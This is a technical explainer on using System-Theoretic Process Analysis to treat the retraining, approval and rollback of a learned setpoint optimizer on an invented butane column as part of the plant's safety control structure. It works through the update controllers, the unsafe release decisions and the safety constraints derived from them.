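# Retraining and updating a plant's learned optimizer as part of the plant's safety control structure

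## Background: learned optimizers, why they are retrained, and how STPA describes control

A learned optimizer is a program, trained on data or in simulation, that chooses operating targets for an industrial plant, such as how hot to run a reactor or how much liquid to return to the top of a distillation column. Process plants have long had automation that holds such targets once somebody has set them, and a learned optimizer takes over part of the setting. Plants change as they age, as their feed varies and as crews repair them, so engineers retrain these programs, and a new version may run the same equipment quite differently from the old one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that grew out of MIT professor Nancy Leveson's work, treats accidents as failures of control. It covers people and organisations as well as machinery, so it can cover how a plant updates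 its optimizer.

### The layers of a plant

An invented distillation column, used here as an example, separates butane from pentane. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a water-cooled condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as butane product. The rest, called reflux, runs back down the column and washes pentane out of the rising vapour. More steam and more reflux give purer butane, but they cost money and add to the condenser's load. If vapour arrives faster than the condenser can condense it, the pressure in the column rises.

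The plant's ordinary automation, the distributed control system (DCS), works through loops. Each loop measures one quantity, compares it with a target called the setpoint, and moves a valve to reduce the difference. On this column, one loop holds a tray temperature by adjusting the steam, another holds the reflux flow, and a third holds the pressure at 4.5 bar by adjusting the cooling water. A loop can make a correction only if its valve can move further in the direction needed. Once the cooling-water valve is fully open, for example, the pressure loop can't counter a further rise in pressure.

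The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from the DCS and has its own sensors, logic and valves. It cuts off the steam at 6 bar whatever the DCS is doing, so a bad setpoint or a crashed server does not disable this trip. But the SIS acts only on the limits its designers foresaw, and only once the plant has reached them.

Operators watch all of this from a control room, answer alarms and change setpoints by hand. On the invented column they share that last task with a learned optimizer. Every ten minutes it reads the column's temperatures, flows, pressure and product analysis, then writes new setpoints for the tray temperature and the reflux flow. Operators can switch it off. It never touches a valve, which sounds reassuring until one remembers that a loop tracks a poor setpoint just as well as a good one. (A few programs go further and take direct control of equipment, among them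 one that ENEOS Materials adopted for a distillation column in Japan, as its vendor Yokogawa (2023) announced.)

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts a plant's computing into levels, from field devices at level 0, through local controllers and the DCS, to site-wide systems at level 3 and business networks above. Its examples of machine learning at the plant levels mostly detect anomalies, predict maintenance needs or advise operators. A program that writes setpoints without waiting for approval has more authority than nearly all of these examples.

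### How engineers make a learned optimizer

Training usually begins with the plant's archive of past measurements. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) point out that historical inputs are often strongly correlated because control systems and operating habits move several variables together. If operators have always raised steam and reflux at the same time, the archive shows almost nothing about the effect of reflux alone. Engineers fill such gaps with a plant simulator, a computer model of the plant in which a program can try settings that would be too risky on real equipment.

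In one design, Rebello and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated operating points of a gas-separation unit to predict purity, recovery and energy use from the unit's settings. A search routine then uses these predictions to look for the best settings within the limits.

Another design is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which action to take in which situation. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the underlying problem in a form that reduces to

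$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \phi_t(x_t,u_t,x_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}[x_t\in\mathbb{X}_t]\ \ge\ 1-\delta_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the plant at step $t$, $u_t$ is the action (for the column, the two setpoints), and $\phi_t$ is the cost of that step, such as steam used or product off specification. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions. $\mathbb{X}_t$ is the set of permitted states, and the designers will tolerate a probability of up to $\delta_t$ that the state leaves this set. For batch processes, the survey describes training the policy at length on an approximate simulator, then training it further on the real plant to correct what the simulator got wrong. It also warns in a footnote that the usual framework for constrained learning satisfies constraints only in expectation, which is typically not enough for engineering systems.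 A policy can respect the pressure limit on average over many runs and still break it in some of them.

The formula also gives a fair idea of what a new version can change. Retraining changes the weights, the learned numbers that make up $\pi$. An engineer may also change the price of steam in $\phi_t$, widen the permitted range, add an input to $x_t$, or restore last year's version. All of these are model updates, even if only one number in a configuration file changes.

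### Why engineers retrain them

Over a year, scale builds up inside the column's condenser tubes and the condenser loses capacity. A pair of setpoints that was harmless in spring drives the cooling-water valve fully open by August. During a turnaround, a planned shutdown for maintenance, a crew cleans the tubes, which abruptly raises the condenser's capacity above what the recent data show. Rebello and colleagues list other causes of change in a plant: variable feed, ageing catalyst, and adsorbents that lose capacity. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), which concerns soft sensors (programs that estimate a quality no instrument measures continuously), adds instrument drift, equipment maintenance and switches of control policy. A replacement thermometer that reads one degree higher than the old one changes the optimizer's inputs even though nothing in the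 column has changed.

The result is commonly called drift, a growing difference between how the plant now behaves and the data the model was trained on. CISA and its partners list reduced safety and lost productivity among its possible effects.

Even a good network often does not learn the drift, and *Staying Alive* (Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The training data may span a short time compared with the pace of the change, and measurement noise may hide what little change there is within that span. Plants also do not usually measure the drifting quantity itself, such as the amount of scale in the tubes.

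Rebello and colleagues show how large the resulting error can be, using a simulated unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide and must produce methane at least 90% pure. When they raised the carbon dioxide in the feed from 40% to 50%, purity at the existing settings fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. Because feed composition was not among its inputs, the network still predicted 92.3%, and a new search would have returned the same settings. The researchers then ran 45 trials around the current operating point and continued training the network on the 43 that settled. The new settings gave 90.3% purity, although the retrained network had predicted 92.2%. The unit stayed within specification only because the search used a purity target two percentage points above the limit.

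Their second disturbance is more troubling because test scores did not reveal a retrained network's error. The adsorbent slowly lost half its capacity, and the researchers retrained the network partway through the decline, before purity reached the limit. When they used new data from across the rest of the decline, the network predicted 95.4% purity, but the plant ended at 88.6%, below the limit. When they used data from the final, most degraded condition, the plant ended at 92.6%. The two retrained networks had nearly the same purity error on held-out data, 0.57 and 0.51 percentage points. The failed network's held-out data came from the same mixture of conditions as its training data, so its score did not reflect the error at the end of the decline.

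These results come from simulations run under favorable conditions. The same equations generated the training data and simulated the plant. On a real unit, where a cycle takes about 13 minutes and settling takes 15 or more cycles, 45 trials would take about a week, much of it perhaps off specification. Choosing the better training data also required the researchers to know in advance how much the adsorbent would degrade. Only product quality was at stake, not safety. Still, the same mechanism applies to the butane column, where the model lacks the condenser's state as an input and mispredicts pressure.

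Plants differ in when they retrain. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), another paper on soft sensors, distinguishes a fixed rhythm, such as daily or weekly, from retraining that starts when a monitor detects drift. Rebello and colleagues use a trigger of the second sort. It adds up the relative shortfall of purity $y$ below a reference value $r$, cycle by cycle:

$$I(n)=\sum_{i=n_0}^{n}\max\Big(0,\frac{r-y(i)}{r}\Big).$$

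Retraining starts when $I$ reaches 0.20, which corresponds to 20 cycles at 1% below the reference. In the ageing test, the trigger fired about 65 cycles before purity would have crossed the limit.

Methods of updating the network also differ. Hammond and colleagues separate retraining, which starts again from fresh weights, from fine-tuning, which continues from the current ones. They propose a third method that adjusts a small subset of weights with every new measurement. On a simulated refinery cracking unit, each adjustment took less than a second. When a sensor failed in the same tests, however, the adjustments fitted the network to the false readings. Hammond and colleagues conclude that updating also needs fault detection and data validation.

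### How STPA describes control

The basic unit of STPA is a feedback loop. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) illustrates it with a thermostat. The thermostat is the controller, the heated room is the controlled process, switching the heating on or off is the control action, and the temperature reading is the feedback. The STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) also includes a process model inside the controller. This is what the controller "believes" about the process it controls, in a technical sense that doesn't imply a mind. A thermostat's process model is little more than one number, while an operator's is a mental picture of the column. A learned optimizer's process model is partly in its current inputs and partly in its weights, which hold a relation between settings and results learned in training.

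The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows why the process model matters. Vibration from the unfolding legs produced a signal that normally meant touchdown, so the software registered a landing and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) stresses that no component failed. Each met its specification, and the fault lay in how they interacted. Analysts who look only for broken parts can miss this kind of accident. A well-trained network acting on a plant that has changed since training poses a similar problem.

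An STPA analysis has four steps.

STPA begins with losses and hazards. A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable. For the column, losses include injury, a release of flammable vapour, and wrecked equipment. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as "the column's pressure exceeds its design limit". Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes at this stage. For example, listing a fouled condenser as the hazard would draw attention away from the other causes of high pressure.

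Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram in which authority runs from top to bottom, downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. An arrow means only that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the command or that the feedback is true. Operators are above the optimizer because they can switch it off, and the optimizer is above the DCS loops because it writes their setpoints.

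In the third step, the analysts identify unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe: the controller fails to give it when safety requires it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each entry must state the context that makes the action unsafe. For example, raising the reflux setpoint is routine, but "the optimizer raises the reflux setpoint while the cooling-water valve is fully open" is an unsafe control action. The analysts record it even though the SIS would probably trip the column, because STPA requires them to assume the worst case, in which safeguards may also fail.

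The last step of STPA is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. For example, the optimizer might choose an unsafe reflux setpoint because its training data came from months when the condenser was clean. It could also write a safe, lower setpoint that the DCS never receives because of a network fault.

STPA does not assign probabilities. ICAO notes that the method gives no precise guidance on how to assess, quantify or mitigate a risk, and treats it as a complement to existing safety management. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in many comparisons it found every causal scenario that older methods found, plus others that often involved software. For details, they cite presentations at their workshops.

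### Three things called "model"

Engineers use "model" for both the trained program and the simulator of the plant, and STPA has its own term, "process model". From here on, "model" on its own, as in "model update", means the machine-learned part of the optimizer. The simulator is always called the "plant simulator". "Process model" always has its STPA meaning, which is what a controller believes, and the controller may well be a person.

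The distinction matters most when that person is deciding about a model. Suppose an engineer approves a new version for the butane column, mistakenly believing that its training data cover operation with a fouled condenser. The engineer's process model is then wrong, however good the machine-learned model is.

Process safety law requires a documented review, called management of change (MOC), before certain changes to a hazardous plant. A replacement in kind, meaning one that satisfies the design specification of what it replaces, is exempt.

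Thomas lists four conditions, taken from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for controlling anything. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of how the system behaves. The engineer who approves new versions of the learned model for the column has a goal and can affect the system with a release button. It is much less clear whether the engineer meets the other two conditions, and the same doubt applies to the program that starts retraining at night and to the vendor who supplies the weights. If choosing the learned model changes how the plant is controlled, it matters who controls that choice and what they know.

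## Drawing the people and programs that update the model into the control structure

Most published STPA work on machine-learned systems treats the trained model as finished. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers on such systems, mostly about road vehicles, ships and robots. All 31 analysed the system in operation, but only two, both about autonomous vehicles, also analysed its development process. A typical control structure for a distillation column would show operators above the learned optimizer and DCS loops below it. It would omit the engineer who approves new versions of the optimizer, even though one approval may change how the column runs more than anything the operators do that week.

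The theory behind STPA has long had a place for such an engineer. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) draws two hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it. Each runs from the legislature down through company management to the people who do the work, and information passes between them. For example, an aircraft manufacturer tells airlines what its safety analysis assumed about flying conditions, and the airlines report how the aircraft perform. Near the bottom, a maintenance function sends software revisions and replacement hardware into the operating process and receives problem reports and change requests. If engineers retrain an optimizer every week, this function can send a new control algorithm into the operating process each week.

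*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) applies this arrangement to a single learned model. Its example is a facial recognition system for criminal investigations, drawn as an operational structure and a development structure with the same algorithm at the bottom of both. The development team is a controller, and its decisions about data, modelling and deployment are control actions. This is the closest precedent for what a plant needs, but the system is notional. The researchers had no access to a police version and worked from patents, testimony and public documentation. Their drawing is evidence that STPA can represent development decisions, but not that anyone has used it to catch a dangerous one.

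*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), a doctoral thesis on US Air Force testing, adds a test stage between design and field use. A design is first operated during testing, which can create its own hazards. A new version of an optimizer goes through a similar stage when it first runs on live plant data, and someone is in charge of that stage too.

### The example column

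The following numbers for the butane column are firmer than those in its first sketch and replace them. Every five minutes the optimizer writes one setpoint for the steam flow to the bottom of the column, between 8 and 12 tonnes per hour (t/h), and another for the temperature to which a preheater warms the feed, between 60 and 90 °C. Operators set the reflux by hand.

A hotter feed adds to the condenser's load, as extra steam does, because part of the feed arrives as vapour. The normal pressure is 4.2 bar. An alarm sounds in the control room at 4.5 bar, and the SIS cuts off the steam at 5.0 bar.

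Every Sunday night, a program called the retraining job trains a new version of the optimizer on the last 90 days of plant data and tests it in the plant simulator. On Monday, the site's process engineer decides whether to put it into service. A version in service writes one pair of setpoints every five minutes, so a single approval leads to 2,016 pairs if the version runs for a week.

### Listing who can change the running model

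The drawing starts with a list of every person and program that can change the running model. Going through what defines the optimizer (its weights, reward, limits, inputs and software version) and asking who or what could change each item works better than starting from an organisation chart.

On the example column, this identifies seven update controllers: the data scientists, the retraining job, the process engineer who approves deployment, the control engineers, the MOC reviewers, operations management and the vendor. It can also identify people who had been overlooked, such as an IT administrator who could unknowingly put last month's version of the model back into service by restoring a server from a backup. On this column, only the deployment approver may order a restore. Without such a rule, the administrator would be an eighth update controller.

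Other people influence the model without controlling it. A technician who replaces a thermometer changes what the optimizer reads, and operators who run the column by hand for a week change what the next version learns from. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) offers a workable rule for such cases. Its guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), adapts STPA to machine learning. Under PHASE, an arrow is a control action only if it constrains the behaviour of whatever receives it. Analysts draw other exchanges as horizontal arrows, which represent inputs and outputs.

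DeepSTPA, Qi and colleagues' extension of STPA, is less strict and uses the same solid arrows for human commands and for data passed from one stage of development to the next. The PHASE rule seems better for a plant, because a data archive has no authority over anyone, however important its contents are.

Seven controllers are a lot for a first attempt. Rismani and colleagues advise starting with three or four controllers and controlled processes, connected by four or five control actions, and then refining the structure. A first sketch of the column could include just the data scientists, the retraining job, the approver and the optimizer. The vendor and the MOC reviewers can be left until the second sketch, but the finished structure must include them.

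### Writing down what each one can do

The next step is to list each controller's control actions as verbs with objects. About seven actions cover most of what happens to a model: choose the data, change the reward or the limits, start retraining, promote a version (put it into service), reject it, reverse it (restore its predecessor), and suspend the optimizer so that operators set the targets. "Manages the model" is too vague to be a useful entry, because nobody can say what managing a model too early would mean, whereas promoting a version too early is easy to picture.

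Qi and colleagues give examples of such entries from the development side in their analysis of an automatic emergency braking system for cars, in which a reinforcement-learning program decides when to brake. The developer's control actions include designing the reward function and choosing the training settings. If the developer leaves a secondary goal out of the reward function, the trained program may brake wrongly, and an analysis that begins after deployment would not include that decision.

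Some of their entries, however, are not detailed enough to copy. "Wrong hyperparameter setting" omits the circumstances in which the setting would be wrong, and Leveson and Thomas require a context for every unsafe control action. DeepSTPA also analyzes the layers of the neural network, including, for example, a filter that discards too much of the image. This may help a developer debug a network, but it adds little to a plant's control structure because nobody on the site gives commands to a layer.

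### Marking authority, feedback and time scale

Authority in the control structure means the power to overrule, and job titles can mislead about who has it. One of the three case studies behind PHASE concerns an early-warning program for blood infections in premature infants. Rismani and colleagues had to draw its use in two ways, with physicians above the program if they may ignore an alarm and below it if the hospital requires them to act on it.

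The same can happen on the column. If a site rule requires the engineer who approves updates to promote every version that passes the simulator tests, the retraining job determines what runs and the engineer only signs for it. Authority can also be unclear when the data scientists and the process engineer decide together, at a Monday meeting, whether to release a version. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram of commands and feedback represents such joint decisions poorly, but it still has to show whose refusal would stop the release.

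For each action, the analyst then marks what information comes back and from where. In slides from the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises on space programmes, Crombie and Byrne (2023, *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*) analysed a language-processing tool that searches managers' weekly reports for risks common to several customers. In one of their 13 control structures, the model developer sends tuning criteria down and gets training results back. The developer's decision rule is the false-positive rate that the tool must reach, and the process model is a single number, the rate it has reached.

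The feedback in that loop comes from within the training process, so it shows the developer whether tuning succeeded but not whether the reports have changed since. Crombie and Byrne guard against drift separately, by monitoring the tool's inputs and results in use. For the column, test scores likewise come from the retraining job, while valve positions come from the plant, so an arrow labelled just "performance" would hide where the feedback came from.

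Time scale is easy to leave out because standard control diagrams have no place for it. The column's pressure can rise within minutes, but the approver looks at the optimizer once a week and an MOC review takes about three weeks, so neither the approver nor the reviewers can correct a bad setpoint before it takes effect. The usual remedy for such lags, as Leveson describes it, is to delegate responsibility to a lower level that gets its information sooner. For the column, this means letting operators suspend the optimizer without asking anyone. The MOC reviewers also can't examine each weekly version before the next one arrives, so any authority they have over weekly retraining has to work through rules for the job and its users.

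The control structure of the example column then looks like this, with the slowest controllers at the top. The "acts on" column shows what each controller has authority over, because the rows are not strictly in order of authority.

| Controller | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations management | Data scientists, approver, control engineers, operators | Set production and energy targets; pay for or postpone retraining; order a suspension | Monthly reports, incident reports | Weeks to months |
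| Vendor | Optimizer's software and starting weights | Supply a version; install a patch over a remote link | Support requests, uploaded logs | About every three months |
| MOC reviewers | Data scientists, approver, control engineers | Authorise, refuse or attach conditions to a change | Change request and its test evidence | About three weeks per request |
| Data scientists | Retraining job | Choose data and inputs; change the reward; set test thresholds; start an extra run | Test scores, plant archive | Days to weeks |
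| Retraining job | Candidate versions | Start training; reject a candidate or pass it on | Plant archive, simulator results | Every Sunday night |
| Process engineer (deployment approver) | Learned optimizer | Promote, reject or reverse a version | Test report, weekly summary of column data | Every Monday |
| Control engineers | DCS loops, limits on the optimizer's setpoints | Change limits; retune loops; suspend the optimizer | Trends, valve positions, operators' remarks | Days |
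| Operators | Learned optimizer, DCS loops | Suspend the optimizer; set targets by hand | Control-room displays, alarms | Minutes |
| Learned optimizer | DCS loops | Write steam and preheat setpoints | Temperatures, flows, pressure, product analysis | Five minutes |
| DCS loops | Valves | Open or close a valve | Plant measurements | Seconds |
| SIS | Steam valve | Cut off the steam at 5.0 bar | Its own pressure sensors | Seconds |

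The table is complete enough to use, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the feedback is correct or that anyone reads it.

### Actions with two owners, or with none

Last, the analyst reorganises the table by action, listing everyone who can perform each one, and adds any action that safety requires but nobody on the list performs. Leveson describes a similar gap analysis by an MIT group of the new safety organisation that NASA set up after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The group matched each safety requirement to the people responsible for it. Leveson points out that most organisations have job descriptions, but these do not necessarily separate out the safety duties, so gaps and overlaps can go unnoticed.

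Responsibility for the column's steam limits overlaps. The control engineers keep the 8 to 12 t/h range in the DCS, and the data scientists keep a copy in the training settings. If the engineers lower the upper limit to 11 t/h because the condenser is fouling, but nobody updates the copy, the next version of the optimizer will still be trained with a limit of 12. It may then pair a steam setpoint of 12 with a preheat setpoint chosen to match. The DCS will cut the steam to 11 and leave the preheat unchanged, a combination nobody has tested.

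Promotion also has two owners. The process engineer approves versions on Mondays, but the vendor can install a patch over its remote link on any day. A patch that changes how the software scales one of its inputs is a model update, even if the vendor calls it something else.

Some overlaps are acceptable. Operators, control engineers and management can all suspend the optimizer, which is usually reassuring. But if the night shift suspends it because of rising pressure, the table doesn't list who may resume it or what that person must check first. There is a similar gap if a new version performs badly on a Saturday, when the approver is at home and the operators can suspend the new version but can't restore the old one.

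Leveson gives an example of a task that nobody was responsible for. A US military communications satellite, Milstar, was lost because of a typing error on the tape that loaded data into its launch vehicle's control software. Several groups took part in testing, but each assumed that another was testing with the actual tape, and none was. The column could fail in the same way. The data scientists test a candidate on their own computers, a script converts it into the format the plant's server needs, and the approver reads the test report, so nobody tests the converted file even though everyone does their job.

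There is some evidence from heavy industry that work shared between groups is dangerous. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened where two groups worked on the same thing, although such areas made up a small share of the total. In one plant, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to repair it. These findings concern people and machinery, and nobody seems to have collected equivalent figures for software updates, but they are still a good reason to look at the overlaps first.

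### Whether STPA already covers retraining

The PHASE case study closest to a plant optimizer covers a reinforcement-learning program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. The program takes readings from a glucose monitor and controls how much insulin a pump delivers and when, with no person in between. Rismani and colleagues analysed it in three separate scopes: the program running in the pump, the design of the program, and its use in patient care. In the design scope, the main controller is the developer, who defines the reward, builds the training environment, selects the inputs and decides when and how to evaluate the result, with advice from a doctor. The column's data scientists have almost exactly the same powers.

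But the developer in this study controls only a program in simulation, and the hazards in that scope are simulated doses that are too large or too small. The technology was still at the research stage, and the analysis did not consider operational settings. None of the control actions in the three scopes replaces the program in a pump that a patient already wears. The study therefore has no counterpart to the approver, and nobody in it can reverse a release. For a plant, it is better to show development and operation in one drawing, because they meet at release.

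The PHASE guideline adds a class of loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. Rismani and colleagues say that traditional STPA does not typically consider this source of hazard.

In Leveson's 2011 account of STPA, analysts must consider how controls degrade over time, plan audits and management-of-change procedures to guard against it, and revisit the analysis whenever someone plans a design change. Her list of causes includes control algorithms that maintainers modify badly and what she calls asynchronous evolution, where one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4 with the same guidance software, and was lost shortly after launch. She reports that engineers assessed proposed changes to a US missile defence system by updating the control structure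 and the results of the analysis.

The claim is more accurate as a description of practice. In their survey, Qi and colleagues found that only two of 31 analyses included development, and an analyst who leaves out the people who retrain a model is unlikely to find the mistakes those people make.

A retrained optimizer also differs from the controllers Leveson had in mind. She follows John Thomas in treating the algorithms of automated controllers as basically static, with periodic updates, while people keep adjusting theirs in response to feedback and new goals. The column's optimizer falls in between, because its weights stay fixed from Monday to Monday and then change in response to what happened in the plant. Leveson's examples of degradation, such as corrosion or operators who work around a warning light, are changes for the worse, whereas retraining is meant to improve the optimizer.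 It may do so on average and still make the optimizer worse in hot weather.

The frequency of updates is the harder problem. Leveson expects revisiting the analysis after each planned change to be manageable if engineers have recorded the reasons for their design. That is plausible for a new valve, but much less so for fifty-two sets of weights a year, none of which comes with reasons that anyone could record. The main thing the update controllers add to her scheme is that analysts can examine the arrangement that produces and releases the weights, and need to repeat that analysis only when the arrangement changes.

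Nobody appears to have published an STPA of a process plant's retraining pipeline, though companies may have done such analyses privately. None of the 31 papers surveyed by Qi and colleagues is about a process plant, but their search ended in 2023 and looked only for a few phrases, such as "machine learning", in titles and abstracts. The column's control structure is therefore based on precedents from facial recognition, insulin pumps and car brakes, and a real plant's will probably differ.

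### Whether retraining is control or design

A control engineer might object that updating the model is design work. Whoever sized the condenser also determined how the column behaves, and nobody draws that person above the DCS. The objection has some merit. Leveson keeps development in a separate hierarchy, and calling every past decision a control action would make the drawing useless.

Retraining differs from choosing a condenser when people make the decision repeatedly while the plant runs and each decision depends on feedback from the plant. Both conditions hold for the column. Each new version is trained on 90 days of data from a period in which earlier versions chose the setpoints. If those versions never set steam above 10 t/h, the archive contains almost no recent data at 11 t/h, and the next version will have to extrapolate there. The version the approver promotes in spring therefore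 affects the evidence available in summer, a feedback loop that the condenser's designer was never in.

Which model version to use also depends on timing. A version trained on data from a fouled condenser may be a good choice in the week before a turnaround and a bad one the week after, when the condenser is clean. STPA's timing categories fit this decision well, but they are much less useful for a choice that an engineer made once, before the plant started up.

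Treating the people and programs that update a model as controllers adds very little if the model never changes after deployment. If a vendor trains a network and seals it into a device with no way to change or replace it, the data scientists' boxes in the control structure would have no arrows leading to the plant. Training is part of the design in this case, and an ordinary STPA can treat its flaws as a faulty process model inside the optimizer.

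Few models in a plant are frozen in this sense, though. If the site could retrain its optimizer but hasn't, somebody is withholding a control action during each month of fouling with the old version in place. Even when a network's weights are fixed, people still change its limits and inputs and can turn it off.

Engineers retrain some models once a year, perhaps after each turnaround, which places these models between the sealed device and the weekly job. Whether to include their retraining in the control structure depends mostly on the effort of the analysis. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA, their own method, high for time and difficulty and plain STPA low, but these are one-word ratings. In Rismani and colleagues' third case study, of a text-to-image tool, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying STPA to each scope, after the interviews. A similar effort on the column would cover a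 process that produces fifty-two release decisions a year. For a model with one release a year, it may be simpler to spend those hours examining the new version itself.

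## Finding the model updates that would be unsafe, and how they come to be released

Most of the process engineer's release decisions on the example column will do no harm. Nobody can tell from the weights alone which version will cause trouble, but an analyst can work out when releasing a version, or keeping the old one, would be dangerous, and then ask how competent people might still make that decision.

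For this column, it is enough to consider two hazards: pressure above the design limit, and pentane product that contains more butane than its storage tank can safely hold. Butane boils at about 0 °C at atmospheric pressure and pentane at 36 °C, so any butane left in the pentane raises the pressure in the tank. Too much heat from the steam and the preheater can cause high pressure in the column, but too little leaves butane in the pentane, so an optimizer that uses little steam isn't necessarily safe.

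### Which updates would be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and a link to a hazard. The context is the hardest part to get right. "The process engineer promotes a faulty version" has no context and helps only someone who already knows which versions are faulty. "The process engineer promotes a version in the mistaken belief that the condenser is clean" gives a cause of the action instead of its context. The context should be the true state of the plant, in this case that the condenser is fouled. The mistaken belief belongs in a loss scenario, as one of several possible reasons for the action.

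It can be unsafe for the engineer to promote an update in the wrong conditions, to promote it before something else is ready, or not to promote it at all. If installation takes several steps, stopping it too soon can also be unsafe.

Withholding an update is harder to classify. Strictly, it is the absence of a promotion, but sites also issue holds, which are orders that block all promotions until further notice. A hold has a duration, and the engineer or a manager can place it too late, lift it too soon or forget to lift it.

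If the column has changed since the old version ran on it, that earlier operation is no longer good evidence that reverting to it is safe.

| Controller | Action | Context that makes it unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | Promotes a new version | The feed is changing to one with more propane, which is harder to condense, and the training data contain hardly any | High pressure |
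| Process engineer | Promotes a new version | The data scientists trained it in a plant simulator with a clean condenser, and the real tubes are fouled | High pressure |
| Process engineer | Promotes a new version too early | The version uses cooling-water temperature as an input, but technicians haven't connected the sensor and the input reads zero | High pressure |
| Process engineer | Stops a promotion halfway | The preheater's server has the new version and the column's server still has the old one | Either |
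| Process engineer | Promotes no new version | A crew has plugged leaking condenser tubes, and the running version learned from data with all the tubes in use | High pressure |
| Operations management | Keeps a hold on updates too long | The feed has become richer in butane, and the running version supplies too little heat for it | Butane in the tank |
| Process engineer | Lifts a hold too soon | Technicians have repaired the product analyser, but its false readings are still in the 90 days of training data | Butane in the tank |
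| Process engineer | Reverses to the previous version | That version learned before the crew plugged the tubes | High pressure |
| Process engineer | Reverses too late | The new version has kept the cooling-water valve fully open since Saturday, and the engineer returns on Monday | High pressure |
| Vendor | Installs a patch over the remote link | A cooling-water pump is out of service, and the restart writes default setpoints meant for full cooling | High pressure |

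The half-finished promotion needs some arithmetic. Suppose the site runs the optimizer on two servers, one of which writes the preheat setpoint and the other the steam setpoint. On this column, 10 °C of extra preheat puts about as much heat into the column as 0.5 t/h of extra steam, so the load on the condenser, counted in tonnes of steam per hour, is roughly

$$L = S + 0.05\,(T-60),$$

where $S$ is the steam flow in t/h and $T$ the preheat temperature in °C. The old version uses 11.5 t/h of steam and a feed at 65 °C, which gives a load of 11.75. The new version has learned that waste heat for the preheater is cheap, so it uses 10.3 t/h and 88 °C, a load of 11.7. Either is fine for a condenser that can take 12. But if only the preheater's server gets the new version, the load is 12.9, which is too much. If only the column's server gets it, the load is 10.55, and butane starts to leave with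 the pentane. Testing the two versions separately would reveal neither problem.

Leveson and Thomas also check whether an action can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. The size of a promotion is how far the setpoints move when the new version takes over. Moving the preheat from 65 to 88 °C in five minutes could upset the column even if 88 °C is a good final setpoint.

The claim that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete may be true, but it covers only the types, not the contexts in which an action is unsafe. For example, someone had to know where the feed comes from to write the row about propane.

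### Turning entries into constraints

To get a safety constraint, Leveson and Thomas invert the unsafe control action: if promoting in some context is unsafe, the controller must not promote in that context. On a plant, a constraint also needs an owner, who answers for it by name, and a test that could show it failing. Three entries from the table become:

| Entry | Constraint | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
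| Outdated plant simulator | The process engineer must not promote a version unless the simulator, given last week's setpoints, reproduces the measured cooling-water valve position to within five percentage points | Process engineer | Data scientists submit a version tested in last year's simulator; the release program must refuse it |
| Half-finished promotion | If the two servers report different versions for more than five minutes, the DCS must ignore both and return the steam and preheat setpoints to the operators | Control engineers | On a spare pair of servers, unplug one during installation |
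| No update after condenser work | After any work that changes the condenser's capacity, the optimizer must stay suspended until the engineer has promoted a version tested with the new capacity | Operations manager | Compare a year of condenser work orders with the log of suspensions; every such job needs a matching entry |

The last constraint isn't a literal inversion, because "the engineer doesn't promote a new version after condenser work" would become "the engineer must promote one", which would pressure the engineer to release a version even if no candidate was fit to run. Suspension avoids that pressure, but it is itself a control action that can be unsafe, for example during a feed change on a night shift with one operator, so it needs its own rows in a full table.

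The simulator constraint also has a gap. Once the cooling-water valve is fully open, its position no longer shows how far the condenser falls short. The simulator might then match the valve's position exactly while overestimating the condenser's capacity by 10%. On such days the comparison should use the column's pressure instead.

### Right information, wrong decision

In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) sorts loss scenarios into four classes. In Class 1, the controller receives correct information about the dangerous context and gives the unsafe control action anyway. In Class 2, the information is missing or misleading. Separating the two keeps analysts from attributing every unsafe action to bad data. For a Class 1 scenario, they take the correct input and the unsafe output as given and look for causes in the controller's responsibilities, how it decides, how it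 interprets what it receives, and what other inputs it has.

Thomas, who developed the approach, lists more than a dozen applications over eight years, from satellites to vehicle software, and reports that all of them found causes that earlier analyses had overlooked. Thomas also concedes that the approach takes longer to teach.

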